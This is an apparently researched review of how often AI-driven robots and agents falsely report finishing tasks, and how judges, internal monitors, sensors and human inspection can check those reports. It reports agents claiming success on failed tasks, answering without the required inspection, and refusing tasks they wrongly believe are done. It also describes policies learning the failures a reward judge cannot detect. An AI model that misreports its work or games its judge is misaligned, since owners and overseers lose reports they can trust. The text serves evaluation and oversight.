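*RUIBench* found that the agents often already had enough evidence to avoid false claims, so more images would not prevent every one. A fresh judge that saw only the last images each agent had received spotted 80.9% of the false claims by Codex and 70.2% of those by Claude Code. Codex claimed success without looking at the scene again in 92.1% of cases, and Claude Code in 69.7%. A last look takes little effort compared with the harm of a wrong report, but the model also has to use what it sees.

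### Right answers without the inspection

A report can be true even if the model has not done the work needed to justify it. Suppose someone asks a robot how many mugs are in the house. The robot checks three of the four rooms, finds five mugs and answers "five". If the fourth room has no mugs, the answer is correct, but the robot had not searched enough of the house to establish it.

Ran, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ROAM-Bench*, measured such cases with 250 tasks in 27 simulated indoor environments. Most tasks ask a question about the environment, and some ask the robot to move an object. The test gives three scores:

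A = 1 if the answer or final scene is correct, and 0 otherwise

N = 1 if the model made the required observations and took the required actions, and 0 otherwise

T = A × N

For a counting question, N requires the model to observe every object it should count and look into every room the question covers. A model with A = 1 and N = 0 has answered correctly without the required inspection.

The researchers also applied a stricter check of the evidence, which can require clearer views or visits to every room. The last column below shows how often models passed that check and still got the task wrong.

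| | Correct results | Correct without the required inspection | Wrong despite passing the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 183 | 10 | 27 of 170 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 147 | 30 | 44 of 142 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 136 | 36 | 45 of 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 110 | 31 | 41 of 103 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 110 | 39 | 53 of 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 38 | 37 of 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48 | 22 | 43 of 59 |
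| People (100 tasks) | 84 | 0 | 3 of 73 |

About a quarter of the models' correct results lacked the required inspection, but that figure overstates the problem. Of these 206 cases, 106 came from a task in which the robot must find two landmarks and then report the direction of its starting point. The model receives its starting and final positions, so it can work out the direction without finding the landmarks. A model that does this doesn't follow the full instruction, but its answer is still well founded.

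The other 100 cases, out of 1,540 episodes, are more worrying. In 85 of them, the model had not observed every required object. One model correctly reported six mirrors after observing only five. Another observed all four side tables but never explored one of the rooms it was supposed to search. A hidden verifier that checks only the answer would count both reports as correct, but answering before finishing the search could produce a false report in another house.

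Ran and colleagues also tested whether better input would improve the answers to 139 of the questions. The seven models had originally answered 45.2% correctly. Showing them the relevant images from their own earlier exploration raised this to 49.4%. Adding views from other attempts, including views of objects they had missed, raised it to 58.4%. Missing views therefore seem to have caused more wrong answers than failure to retrieve views the models already had. Even with a complete set of colour images, the models answered only 64.9% correctly, so they also had trouble combining views of the same rooms and objects.

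### Losing track of the work

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (March 2026) connected four language models to a simulated household robot. The models received no images, so poor vision cannot explain their false claims. Instead, one tool gave them a text description of nearby objects and their positions, taken directly from the simulator. Other tools moved the robot, picked up objects and put them down, and returned whether each action had worked.

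The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. After each success, the robot had to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them. At the end, the model reported whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared this report with the simulator's data. The table combines the two tasks, with counts calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Runs | Actual successes | Actual failures | Failures that the model believed were successes |
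|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 165 | 120 | 45 | Some |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 34 | 0 | None possible |
| Qwen3 Coder | 720 | 532 | 188 | Some |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 617 | 542 | 75 | All 75 |

DeepSeek believed that it had succeeded in every run. Its confusion matrix, which sets actual results against believed ones, is therefore:

| DeepSeek V3.1 | Believed success | Believed failure |
|---|---|---|
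| Actual success | 542 | 0 |
| Actual failure | 75 | 0 |

Its beliefs were right in 88% of runs, but its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. Shaji and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also significantly overestimated their success. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed here, so its perfect record doesn't show whether it would have recognised a failure. In VIGIL, the same model claimed success after most of its failures.

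Some models refused to start a task on the grounds that they had already completed it. The study counts a run as a failure if the model still refuses after ten requests. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek failed only on the second task, a swap, which followed a completed first task, so they may sometimes have confused the two. But the study doesn't give the number of refusals, and the swap was harder, which could also explain the failures.

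A model's false verdict on one task could also affect later tasks, because the system stored each run in a searchable memory, labelled with that verdict. Qwen3 Coder's success at swapping objects fell slightly as memories accumulated, and the researchers suspect false labels were the reason. They did not test this by correcting the labels, and the overall effect of memory on success was unclear.

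These are older models, and the objects always started in the same places. The DeepSeek model was also heavily compressed to run on local computers, which may have made it less reliable. Newer models can still lose track of a task. In *RoboARCade*, when Astra had camera images and depth measurements, it moved on from a named single-object subtask 118 times. The subtask was not done in 70 of those cases (59%), although Astra may sometimes have planned to return to it.

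Better visual information seems to help with such intermediate judgements. With the more elaborate visual interface, Claude Fable left subtasks undone in 24 of 75 cases, down from 56 of 95. But the share of its end-of-episode claims that were false fell only slightly, from 45% to 41%.

### Which findings apply to specialised models

Nearly all of these results come from general models. The MoveCube failures, the unopened cupboards and the correct answers without inspection have not been shown for RynnBrain, RoboBrain or Gemini Robotics-ER.

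*RoboQuest* includes a specialised action policy, a version of π0.5 trained separately for each task on 500 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 2% of episodes on the easiest task and in none on the other nine. Most episodes ended when time ran out, so they provide little evidence of whether the policy could judge when to submit.

For their system, Chen, Fang and Liu fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to recognise when a subtask is finished, using 71,835 examples from RoboMME's demonstrations. After every 16 control steps, this monitor uses recent images to classify the current subtask as finished or unfinished. The system adds finished subtasks to a progress record, which Astra uses to choose the next one. A false "finished" could therefore make Astra skip an unfinished subtask. In one task, Astra checks the monitor's report of a button press against earlier images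 before the system continues. Chen, Fang and Liu did not measure how often the monitor was wrong while the robot was working.

The direct evidence on embodied brain models still comes from VIGIL, where some made false claims and others often failed to report finished work. Chen and colleagues found that MiMo-Embodied-7B, for example, mostly kept moving around after it had reached the goal. Training such a model to report sooner could reduce missing reports, but it could also add false claims in search tasks, where general models already often stop too soon.

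## How well a second judge can check the claim

A second judge helps most when it uses another model or other evidence, so that its mistakes differ from those of the model that did the work. The table shows how five kinds of check apply to a robot's report that it put a mug on the upper rack of a dishwasher.

| Check | Evidence | Error it may catch | Error it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges a recording | Images and the instruction | The mug is still on the counter | The mug overlaps the rack in the image but lies in front of it |
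| Monitor inside the action policy | The policy's internal signals | The arm misses its grasp and keeps going | The arm smoothly puts the wrong mug on the rack |
| Force or touch sensor | Forces at the wrist or fingers | The gripper closed on nothing | The mug tipped over after its release |
| Fixed sensor | For example, a scale under the rack | No weight reached the rack | A bowl of the same weight is there instead |
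| Person | Whatever they look at or touch | The robot misunderstood the request | Anything they don't inspect |

### Models that judge a recording

Any vision-language model can judge a recording, but several teams have trained models specifically for this task. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to check plans and single steps. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained to score whole attempts from 1 to 5.

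*FailBench*, released in September 2026, compares 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Twelve sources used real robots and two used simulation. The robot failed in 1,176 attempts. About three-quarters of these failures happened on their own, and people staged or constructed the rest. The labels come from the original sources, but FailBench's developers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

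The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. The last column shows how the model behind each specialised detector scored before it was trained to detect failures.

| Judge | Type | Average | Contact-rich assembly | Base model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 | |
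| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 | |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 | |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Embodied brain model | 0.61 | 0.49 | |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Embodied brain model | 0.54 | 0.50 | |
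| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 | |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| FailSense-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Even the best judge misjudged about one in four attempts. On the assembly recordings, in which a robot aligns, twists and pushes small parts on a test board, most judges did no better than guessing. Other sources were far easier, and Gemma scored 0.95 on one of them. FailBench's developers think the difference depends on what evidence a verdict requires. A judge can usually tell which object moved, but often can't tell whether the gripper is touching it or whether a peg is fully in its hole. The assembly scores fit this explanation, but the developers reached it by reading examples and did not sort the attempts by the kind of evidence needed.

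All five failure detectors scored below their base models. RoboReward, ViFailback and RoboFAC lost between 4 and 9 points, while Guardian and FailSense lost 0.3 points or less. FailSense's base model already scored close to chance.

The two embodied brain models, both from Tencent, also did worse than most of the general models. Size may explain much of this for HY-Embodied-0.5, which has 2 billion parameters and scored about the same as the general Qwen model of that size. FailBench did not test RynnBrain, RoboBrain or Gemini Robotics-ER. It also did not test GPT-6 Astra or the other frontier models of autumn 2026, which may do better than 0.77.

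FailBench leaves out some cases that a judge will encounter in practice. For three of its sources, the developers removed attempts that the original labels placed between success and failure. A mug standing on the rack at a bad angle would probably be one of these.

### A tendency to approve

Some judges tend to assume success when the images are ambiguous, as FailBench's developers saw in Gemma's reasoning. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning left open whether the toy was inside, but Gemma still approved the attempt. In another, a gripper had failed to close on some grapes. The grapes seemed to be between its jaws in one camera view, and Gemma approved the attempt even though two other views showed them on the table.

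Such examples from one model don't establish an error rate. In a small set of 30 failed household tasks, Gemma recognised 22 of the failures, GPT-4o 16 and Gemini 3 Flash 12, so Gemini approved more than half of the failed attempts. In a later run with more deterministic settings, Gemini recognised 17.

RoboFAC errs in the opposite direction. In a test on 60 attempts, it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. A judge like this would rarely accept a false claim of success, but it would make the robot redo almost every task it had finished.

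Gemma wrote more reasoning before its wrong answers (1,868 characters on average) than before its right ones (1,464), so it wasn't simply rushing through the hard cases. But hard cases could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so we can't tell from these averages what would happen if Gemma reasoned longer about the same attempt.

Pacaud and colleagues trained one version of their model to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy on single steps from 0.80 to 0.83 and increased the time per verdict from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. It can help a model use what is in the images, but it can't reveal a mug hidden behind a rack.

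### Cropping, voting and extra views

In a wide shot of a kitchen, the part of the image that shows whether the task succeeded may be tiny. FailBench therefore used one model to draw a box around that part, based on four frames and the instruction. It then cropped the images from fixed cameras to the box and gave them to the judge.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the background. When Gemma was the judge, blacking out everything outside the box scored 0.784, almost as high as cropping at 0.787, while enlarging the crop lowered the score to 0.774.

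The gain is modest. Gemma's score on uncropped images differed by 1.7 points between two of FailBench's runs, perhaps because one used more deterministic settings. Assembly also remained difficult. Gemini scored 0.59 on it with cropping, and the best score from any combination was 0.65.

A majority vote among the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. If their errors had been independent, a vote among judges with scores of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69 should have reached about 0.83. All three agreed on a wrong verdict for only 134 attempts, which suggests that they could correct one another, but two of the three evidently often misjudge the same attempt.

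Adding camera views may help more than either method. In tests by Pacaud and colleagues, accuracy on single steps was 0.72 with one view and 0.83 with several views given to the judge as separate images. Combining the views into one grid lowered accuracy to 0.74. These averages include test data similar to the training data, so the gain could be smaller in a new kitchen.

### Why the detector builders report better results

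The builders mainly argue that general models have seen too few robot failures. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the builders create failures from them. Pacaud and colleagues altered the robot's actions in simulation, for example by leaving the gripper open. For real recordings, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the video, or replaced the final image with the first one to show no progress. Lee and colleagues also changed instructions and cut successful videos short.

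Guardian correctly judged 86%, 77% and 85% of single steps on three test sets from outside its training data, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. FailBench confirms that Guardian works on similar data, with balanced accuracies of 0.74 and 0.85 on two sets that Guardian's developers built. But on the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60, below its base model's 0.64.

One likely reason is that manufactured failures contain clues that real ones lack. For instance, when the last image is an exact copy of the first, a model can detect the failure without understanding the task. A real robot that misses a mug will usually have moved something, even if only its arm, so its first and last images will differ.

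Accuracy can also be misleading when most attempts fail. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy on real recordings, but 79.7% of those attempts were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings, including many failures. Besides estimating progress, it learned to pick the better of two attempts. They tested it on 30 successes and 70 failures from a real arm and reported an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

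F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If F1 is calculated with failures as the positive class, as is usual, a judge that always answers "failure" on these 100 attempts gets a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. Robometer may judge much better than that, but we can't tell from its F1 of 0.81 alone.

For RoboReward, the difference comes partly from what its developers wanted it to do. They measured how far its scores were from the correct ones on the five-level scale. The 8B model was off by 0.67 levels on average, compared with 0.89 for its base model, 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which came 11th of 22 models.

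A completion check depends mainly on telling "near completion" (level 4) from "perfect completion" (level 5). A model can get closer to the right level on average without getting any better at this distinction. When FailBench turned a sample of RoboReward's test recordings into a yes-or-no test, RoboReward and its base model both scored 0.71. That test left out level 4, where a completion check is hardest.

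The best evidence for specialised detectors comes from using one on a robot. Pacaud and colleagues added one as a judge to a robot system that put food in a box, sorted fruit and stacked cups. When the judge detected a failure, the system could retry up to three times. In half the trials, a person interfered by moving or swapping objects. The table combines the results from the three tasks.

| Judge | Normal conditions | With interference |
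|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Base model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

With interference, even the untrained judge helped a great deal, because there were many failures to catch. Under normal conditions, the system completed six fewer tasks with the untrained judge than with none. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the judge's poor ability to tell success from failure. If the judge wrongly reports a failure, the robot may pick up a correctly placed cup and drop it.

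A specialised detector can be better on tasks and cameras like those in its training data. Owners can find out which kind of judge works better for their own robot by running both on some of its labelled attempts.

### Monitors that read the action policy

A monitor inside the action policy can raise an alarm while the arm is still moving, whereas a judge of recordings usually works after the attempt. *SAFE* (2025) describes such a monitor, which reads the policy's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next movement. The developers recorded these numbers during successful and failed runs of several tasks, then trained a small network to turn them into a risk score. The score takes less than a thousandth of a second to calculate.

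In one simulated test, successful runs ended early and failed runs continued to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted time would have scored perfectly. The developers removed this shortcut by comparing all runs of a task after the same amount of elapsed time.

On a real robot arm, SAFE ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 87% of the time for tasks it was trained on. For tasks left out of its training, it did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

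*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no recordings of failures. It looks for camera images unlike those from successful runs, combined with high uncertainty about the next movements. Either sign alone can be harmless. A new tablecloth, for example, makes the image unfamiliar but need not affect the task. The paper tests FIPER on policies trained for a single task and leaves large VLAs to future work.

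Both methods need access to the policy's internals, which a company selling a closed model may not provide. They also can't be expected to catch the planner's mistakes. If the planner chooses the wrong mug, the policy may carry out the instruction with no sign of trouble.

### Setting the alarm from successful runs

A risk score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one from past successes. Suppose a team has 19 successful runs and accepts a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. From other successful runs, it first calculates the average risk score μₜ at each moment t. It then finds how far the score in each of the 19 runs ever rose above that average:

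Dⱼ = max over t of (sⱼₜ − μₜ)

Here sⱼₜ is the score of run j at moment t. The team puts the 19 values of D in order, from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 19 runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th value is 0.20, the threshold is

δₜ = μₜ + 0.20

If the average score halfway through the task is 0.30 and the margin above it is 0.20, the monitor raises an alarm when the score at that point exceeds 0.50. *SAFE* uses a version in which the margin also changes over time.

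The method works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 19, its value of D is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It crosses the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%.

This argument doesn't involve failed runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor whose score never changed would satisfy the guarantee without detecting any failures. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are correct, because that also depends on how often the robot fails.

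A stricter limit on the false-alarm rate requires more successful runs. With n successful runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99.

### When conditions change

The counting argument fails if the new run differs systematically from the old ones. In a darker kitchen, the risk score might rise even when the robot is doing well, so far more than 10% of successful runs could set off the alarm. *SAFE* set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. In three of five test settings, the monitor raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

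In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the monitor for such changes. They added objects to the scene, changed the background or reworded the instruction, and ran the policy again. They used these runs to train the risk score and set the threshold. The table shows F1 scores on a real robot arm with two policies, averaged over nine thresholds.

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
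|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0 it still scored well below a rule that always predicts failure. That rule is useless because it would stop every run. It scored well because more than half of the test runs failed, and because the averages include results at strict thresholds, where a monitor misses many failures.

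Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. Their threshold reflects a mixture of conditions they chose, and a new kitchen may not resemble any of them. After a change of room, camera or policy, it is safest to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

### Force, weight and fixed sensors

A camera may not show whether the rack supports the mug, but a force sensor in the robot's wrist can provide evidence. A 300-gram mug pulls down with about 2.9 newtons. As the arm lowers the mug onto the rack, the reading should fall towards zero while the gripper is still closed, because the rack is taking the weight. If the reading stays at 2.9 newtons, only the gripper is supporting the mug, and the robot shouldn't let go.

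The reading doesn't show whether the mug is resting on the rack or on the open dishwasher door, so the robot must also compare the height of its gripper with the height of the rack. The check also ends when the gripper opens, so it can't detect the mug tipping over a second later.

Touch sensors in the fingers can detect an empty grasp or a slipping object. The planner could receive these readings alongside the images.

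Fixed sensors can detect the result where it should appear. A scale under the rack can detect the mug's weight, and a switch can detect whether the door is shut. Each sensor checks only one kind of result and has to be installed beforehand. That makes sense in a warehouse where a robot fills the same bins all day, but less so in a home, where the next request may involve a bookshelf that has no sensors.

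It is uncertain how much these signals would help a judge. Four of FailBench's sources include recordings of force or sound, but the judges received only images and instructions. Giving the judges force data for the same assembly attempts would show whether their near-chance scores come from missing evidence or a poor understanding of the task.

### Human inspection

A person in the room can open the dishwasher, look behind the mug and try to move it. If they made the request, they can also tell whether the robot misunderstood it. A person who sees only the robot's video lacks most of these advantages.

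Inspection takes time, so developers want to automate it. *FailBench* describes an evaluation called RoboArena, in which people at seven institutions compared robot policies over 600 episodes without knowing which policy they were watching. More often, researchers compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials each, too few to tell them apart reliably.

Human labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. FailBench's developers had to replace some of the labelled attempts they inspected, and Lee and colleagues discarded test examples when a person could not confirm the score. A written criterion, such as "upright on the upper rack, with the door able to close", helps because two people can otherwise disagree about a tilted mug even when both have seen the scene correctly.

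### When the judge supplies the reward

A judge's errors can spread further when a developer uses its verdicts as rewards to train a policy, because the training makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever the judge approves.

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p. The judge approves successes at rate t and failures at rate f. The policy then earns approval at the rate

pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

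As long as the judge approves finished tasks at a higher rate (t) than unfinished ones (f), and both rates stay the same for every kind of behaviour, a policy that finishes more tasks earns more approval. False approvals weaken the training signal, but the best policy still earns the most approval.

Real judges make more mistakes on some kinds of failure than on others. In the invented example below, the robot can either place the mug carefully or drop it quickly in front of the rack, where it often looks correctly placed. The judge approves 95% of true successes in both columns. In the first column, it approves 40% of all failures. In the second, it approves 10% of failed careful placements and 80% of failed quick drops.

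| Behaviour | True success | Approved, same error rate | Approved, uneven error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful placement | 60% | 73% | 61% |
| Quick drop | 20% | 51% | 83% |

With the uneven judge, training would favour the quick drop, although it succeeds a third as often. The robot would produce more and more of the failures that this judge can't detect.

Liang and colleagues saw something similar on a real arm. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, and the system then ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward's scores still raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 55%, but Robometer's scores raised it to 85%. On a two-stage task, the policy didn't improve with RoboReward but reached 70% with Robometer. This comparison comes from Robometer's developers, who used the smaller, less accurate RoboReward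 model.

Lee and colleagues compared the larger RoboReward model with a human judge and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They trained the same policy with rewards from each, then ran 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

There were so few trials that the gaps between the person and RoboReward could be chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the first task is less likely to be chance, and it shows that specialised robot training alone doesn't make an embodied brain model a good source of rewards. The experiment did not test the two newer versions of that Gemini model that Google has since released.

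In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A learned progress score worked much better as a reward than a learned yes-or-no verdict. This helps explain why these developers focus on progress, even though a completion check needs a yes or no.

If a developer rewards a planner whenever a judge accepts its report of success, the planner may learn to report success in scenes that the judge misreads. The judge's agreement would then be weaker evidence than it was before training. A developer can guard against this by checking the trained planner with people or sensors that had no part in the reward.

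## How far to rely on a completion report

How far to trust a report of success depends on three rates: how often the robot system completes the job, how often it reports success when it has, and how often it reports success when it hasn't. Someone who must accept or reject the work can measure all three in a test, calculate the chance that a report is true, and weigh that chance against the harm a mistake would do.

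### Setting up the test

The tester begins by writing down what must be true when the robot stops. For the dishwasher, the list might require every mug in the kitchen and dining room to be upside down on the upper rack, with the gripper clear and the door able to close. The bread-in-skillet task shows why the gripper condition matters. An existing simulator check for that task relied on height, so it could have passed bread that the robot was still holding above the pan. *CodeActionBench* replaced it with a check that the bread was in the skillet and both grippers had let go. The robot's instruction should include the same conditions as the test, or the test will count misunderstandings as false claims.

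The task also has to be possible within the limits of the test. For each of their 25 tasks, the same developers wrote a working solution that used the same controls as the models, but also used object positions hidden from the models. They set the time limit at five times the length of a demonstration, in simulated time, with a minimum of one minute.

The tester then runs the job many times, with the rooms, objects and lighting that the robot will encounter at work. The system decides when to stop and never receives the verdict. In a real kitchen, a person with the written list can serve as the hidden verifier. This person inspects every attempt, including those that ended with a failure report or no report, before reading any report from the robot.

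### From counts to a probability

The tester sorts the attempts by their true outcome and calculates:

- p, the share of attempts that succeeded
- s, the share of successes that the system claimed as successes
- f, the share of failures that it claimed as successes

True success claims make up p·s of all attempts, and false ones make up (1 − p)·f. The chance that a success claim is true is therefore

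P = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and reported success in 54 of those. It also reported success in 3 of its 20 failures. The formula gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95%, which matches the direct count of 54 true reports of success out of 57.

| System | p | s | f | True success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 73.3% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 54 of 57 (95%) |
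| Claude Opus 5 in the shared harness | 49.3% | 97.3% | 34.2% | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 45.3% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The two Opus systems' success claims were equally likely to be true. One system made false claims in a smaller share of its failures, but it also completed fewer tasks and claimed fewer of its successes, which cancelled the advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash did much worse. It succeeded in 15 of its 75 attempts and made 19 false success claims, so at most 44% of its success claims were true.

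### The same robot on a harder job

The direct count is enough for the jobs in the test, but the formula is useful when the success rate changes. In RoboQuest, the kitchen test by Liu and colleagues, Astra completed 23.2% of episodes. If s and f were the same there as in the first test, then out of 1,000 attempts Astra would complete 232 and claim success on 228 of them. It would fail the other 768 and claim success on 115 of those. Only 228 of its 343 success claims, or 66%, would be true.

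An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. The table applies the same s and f to Astra's success rates on individual RoboQuest tasks.

| Task | Success rate | Chance that a success claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Open a puzzle box and take out what is inside | 96% | 99% |
| Put mugs on the pads that match their hidden labels | 38% | 80% |
| Find the parcels that weigh differently | 10% | 42% |
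| Collect objects hidden around a kitchen | 0% | 0% |

On the last task, every claim of success would be false, even if the system rarely made one. The success rate in the formula should therefore come from the job in question or a very similar one.

The assumption that s and f stay fixed fails badly on RoboQuest itself. There, 309 of Astra's 384 failures ended in a wrong submission, so f was about 80%, not 15%, and only 27% of its submissions were correct. Some of these submissions were probably last attempts rather than claims that the task was finished, but the gap between 66% and 27% still shows that carrying f over from one test to another is risky.

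*FailBench* includes a case in which a similar calculation worked. It used RoboFAC's results on a balanced sample to predict an accuracy of 81.1% on a set with many more failures, close to the published 80.6%. But this was an easy case, because RoboFAC labels almost every attempt a failure. The calculation is a good way to estimate how much a harder job could reduce the value of a claim, but the tester should measure f again on the new job before anyone relies on the result.

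### What a second judge adds

Suppose a second judge is right about 77% of finished jobs and 77% of unfinished ones. Of the 228 true claims in the harder job, it approves 175. Of the 115 false ones, it approves 26. A claim that the judge has approved is then true in 175 of 201 cases, or about 87%. If a is the share of true claims that the judge approves and b is the share of false claims that it approves, the general formula is

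P = p·s·a / (p·s·a + (1 − p)·f·b)

The 77% for the best judge in *FailBench* is a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. A judge that is right about 90% of successes and 64% of failures has the same average but raises the chance that the task was finished only to 83%, compared with 93% if the two rates are reversed. Since judges in that test often approved ambiguous attempts, 83% is the safer figure to plan with.

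The calculation also assumes that the judge spots failures that fooled the first model at least as often as it spots other failures. This is doubtful, because an attempt that looks finished to one model may look finished to another. The two best judges in *FailBench* were Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, both misjudged 27%. Each was wrong about a quarter of the time, so this share would have been only about 14% if their errors were independent. The higher share implies that Gemma was also wrong in roughly 40% of the cases that Gemini misjudged.

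If the second judge approves 40% of the false claims, the chance that an approved claim is true falls from 87% to 79%. If it approves true and false claims equally often, the chance stays at 66%. A robot's planner and its judge could overlap less or more than these two judges do, and the overlap is likely to be largest when the same model does both jobs.

The tester can measure how often the judge is wrong by running it on the claims from the acceptance test and counting its approvals separately for true and false claims. *RUIBench* measured part of this and found that a fresh judge caught 70% to 81% of two coding agents' false claims.

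### How many failures the test needs

Only failed attempts provide information about f, and Astra had just 20 of them. A 95% confidence interval shows which values of f are reasonably compatible with that sample. For x false claims in n failures, the Wilson interval, which works fairly well with small samples, is

(f̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(f̂(1 − f̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where f̂ = x/n and z = 1.96. With 3 false claims in 20 failures, it runs from about 5% to 36%. On the harder job, with a success rate of 23.2%, those two values of f would make a success claim true 85% or 45% of the time. The 66% is therefore a rough estimate even if f doesn't change between jobs.

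A record with no false claims doesn't show that f is zero. To be 95% confident that f is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures without a false claim, because if f were 1%, the chance of seeing none in n failures would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If there is one false claim, the tester needs about 470 failures.

A robot with a high success rate needs many attempts to produce that many failures. At Astra's 73% success rate, 300 failures would take about 1,125 attempts. Astra's model use in *CodeActionBench* cost an average of $3.37 per attempt, so the test would cost about $3,800, not including a real robot or a person to inspect the results. Staged failures are cheaper, but a mug that someone deliberately left in front of the rack may be easier to notice than one the robot misplaced. Staged failures can therefore supplement natural ones but shouldn't replace them.

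Improving the robot can be easier than proving that it almost never reports a failed task as a success. Suppose an owner wants 99% of success claims to be true, and the system correctly reports 98% of its successes. If the robot succeeds at 23.2% of tasks, f, the share of failures reported as successes, would have to be below 0.3%, and confirming that would take about 1,000 failures with no false claim. If it succeeds at 90% of tasks, f could be almost 9%, and 33 failures with no false claim would be enough.

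### Repeated tests, retries and long service

These sample sizes assume that the attempts are independent. The three attempts at each *CodeActionBench* task shared a starting scene, and Opus in Claude Code failed all three attempts at 11 of the 25 tasks, which accounted for 33 of its 41 failures. A model that misreads a scene on one attempt may well misread it the same way on the other two.

A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is

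effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 failures come from 100 scenes with three repeats each, and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 150 independent failures. With no false claims, they show only that f is below about 2%. New scenes therefore provide more information than further repeats. When repeats are unavoidable, the tester can calculate the interval by resampling whole scenes rather than single attempts.

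A robot that has already failed twice is probably facing a harder job than usual, so a success claim on the third attempt deserves less trust than one on the first. The values of p, s and f for third attempts at work should come from third attempts in the test.

Small error rates also add up over time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a progression from robots that carry out single actions to ones with a standing role, such as making breakfast. If each success claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that 20 claims in a row are all true is only about 36%. An owner who doesn't check them should expect about one to be false.

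### Failure reports and missing reports

In *CodeActionBench*, the three systems in the table above reported failure 42 times, and the task had failed in 40 of those cases. But the reliability of failure reports also depends on the success rate. If a robot misreported results at the same rates as Astra but succeeded 99% of the time, most of its failure reports would be wrong, because it would have so many successes to misreport. It makes sense to check the scene after a failure report before letting the robot repeat the work.

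A missing report doesn't show what the model would have reported, so it should have its own column in the results. In that test, 345 of the 354 attempts without a report, across all nine systems, had failed. But in the VIGIL test of simulated homes, InternVL3.5-38B left half of its completed tasks unreported, so for such a system a missing report is weak evidence of failure.
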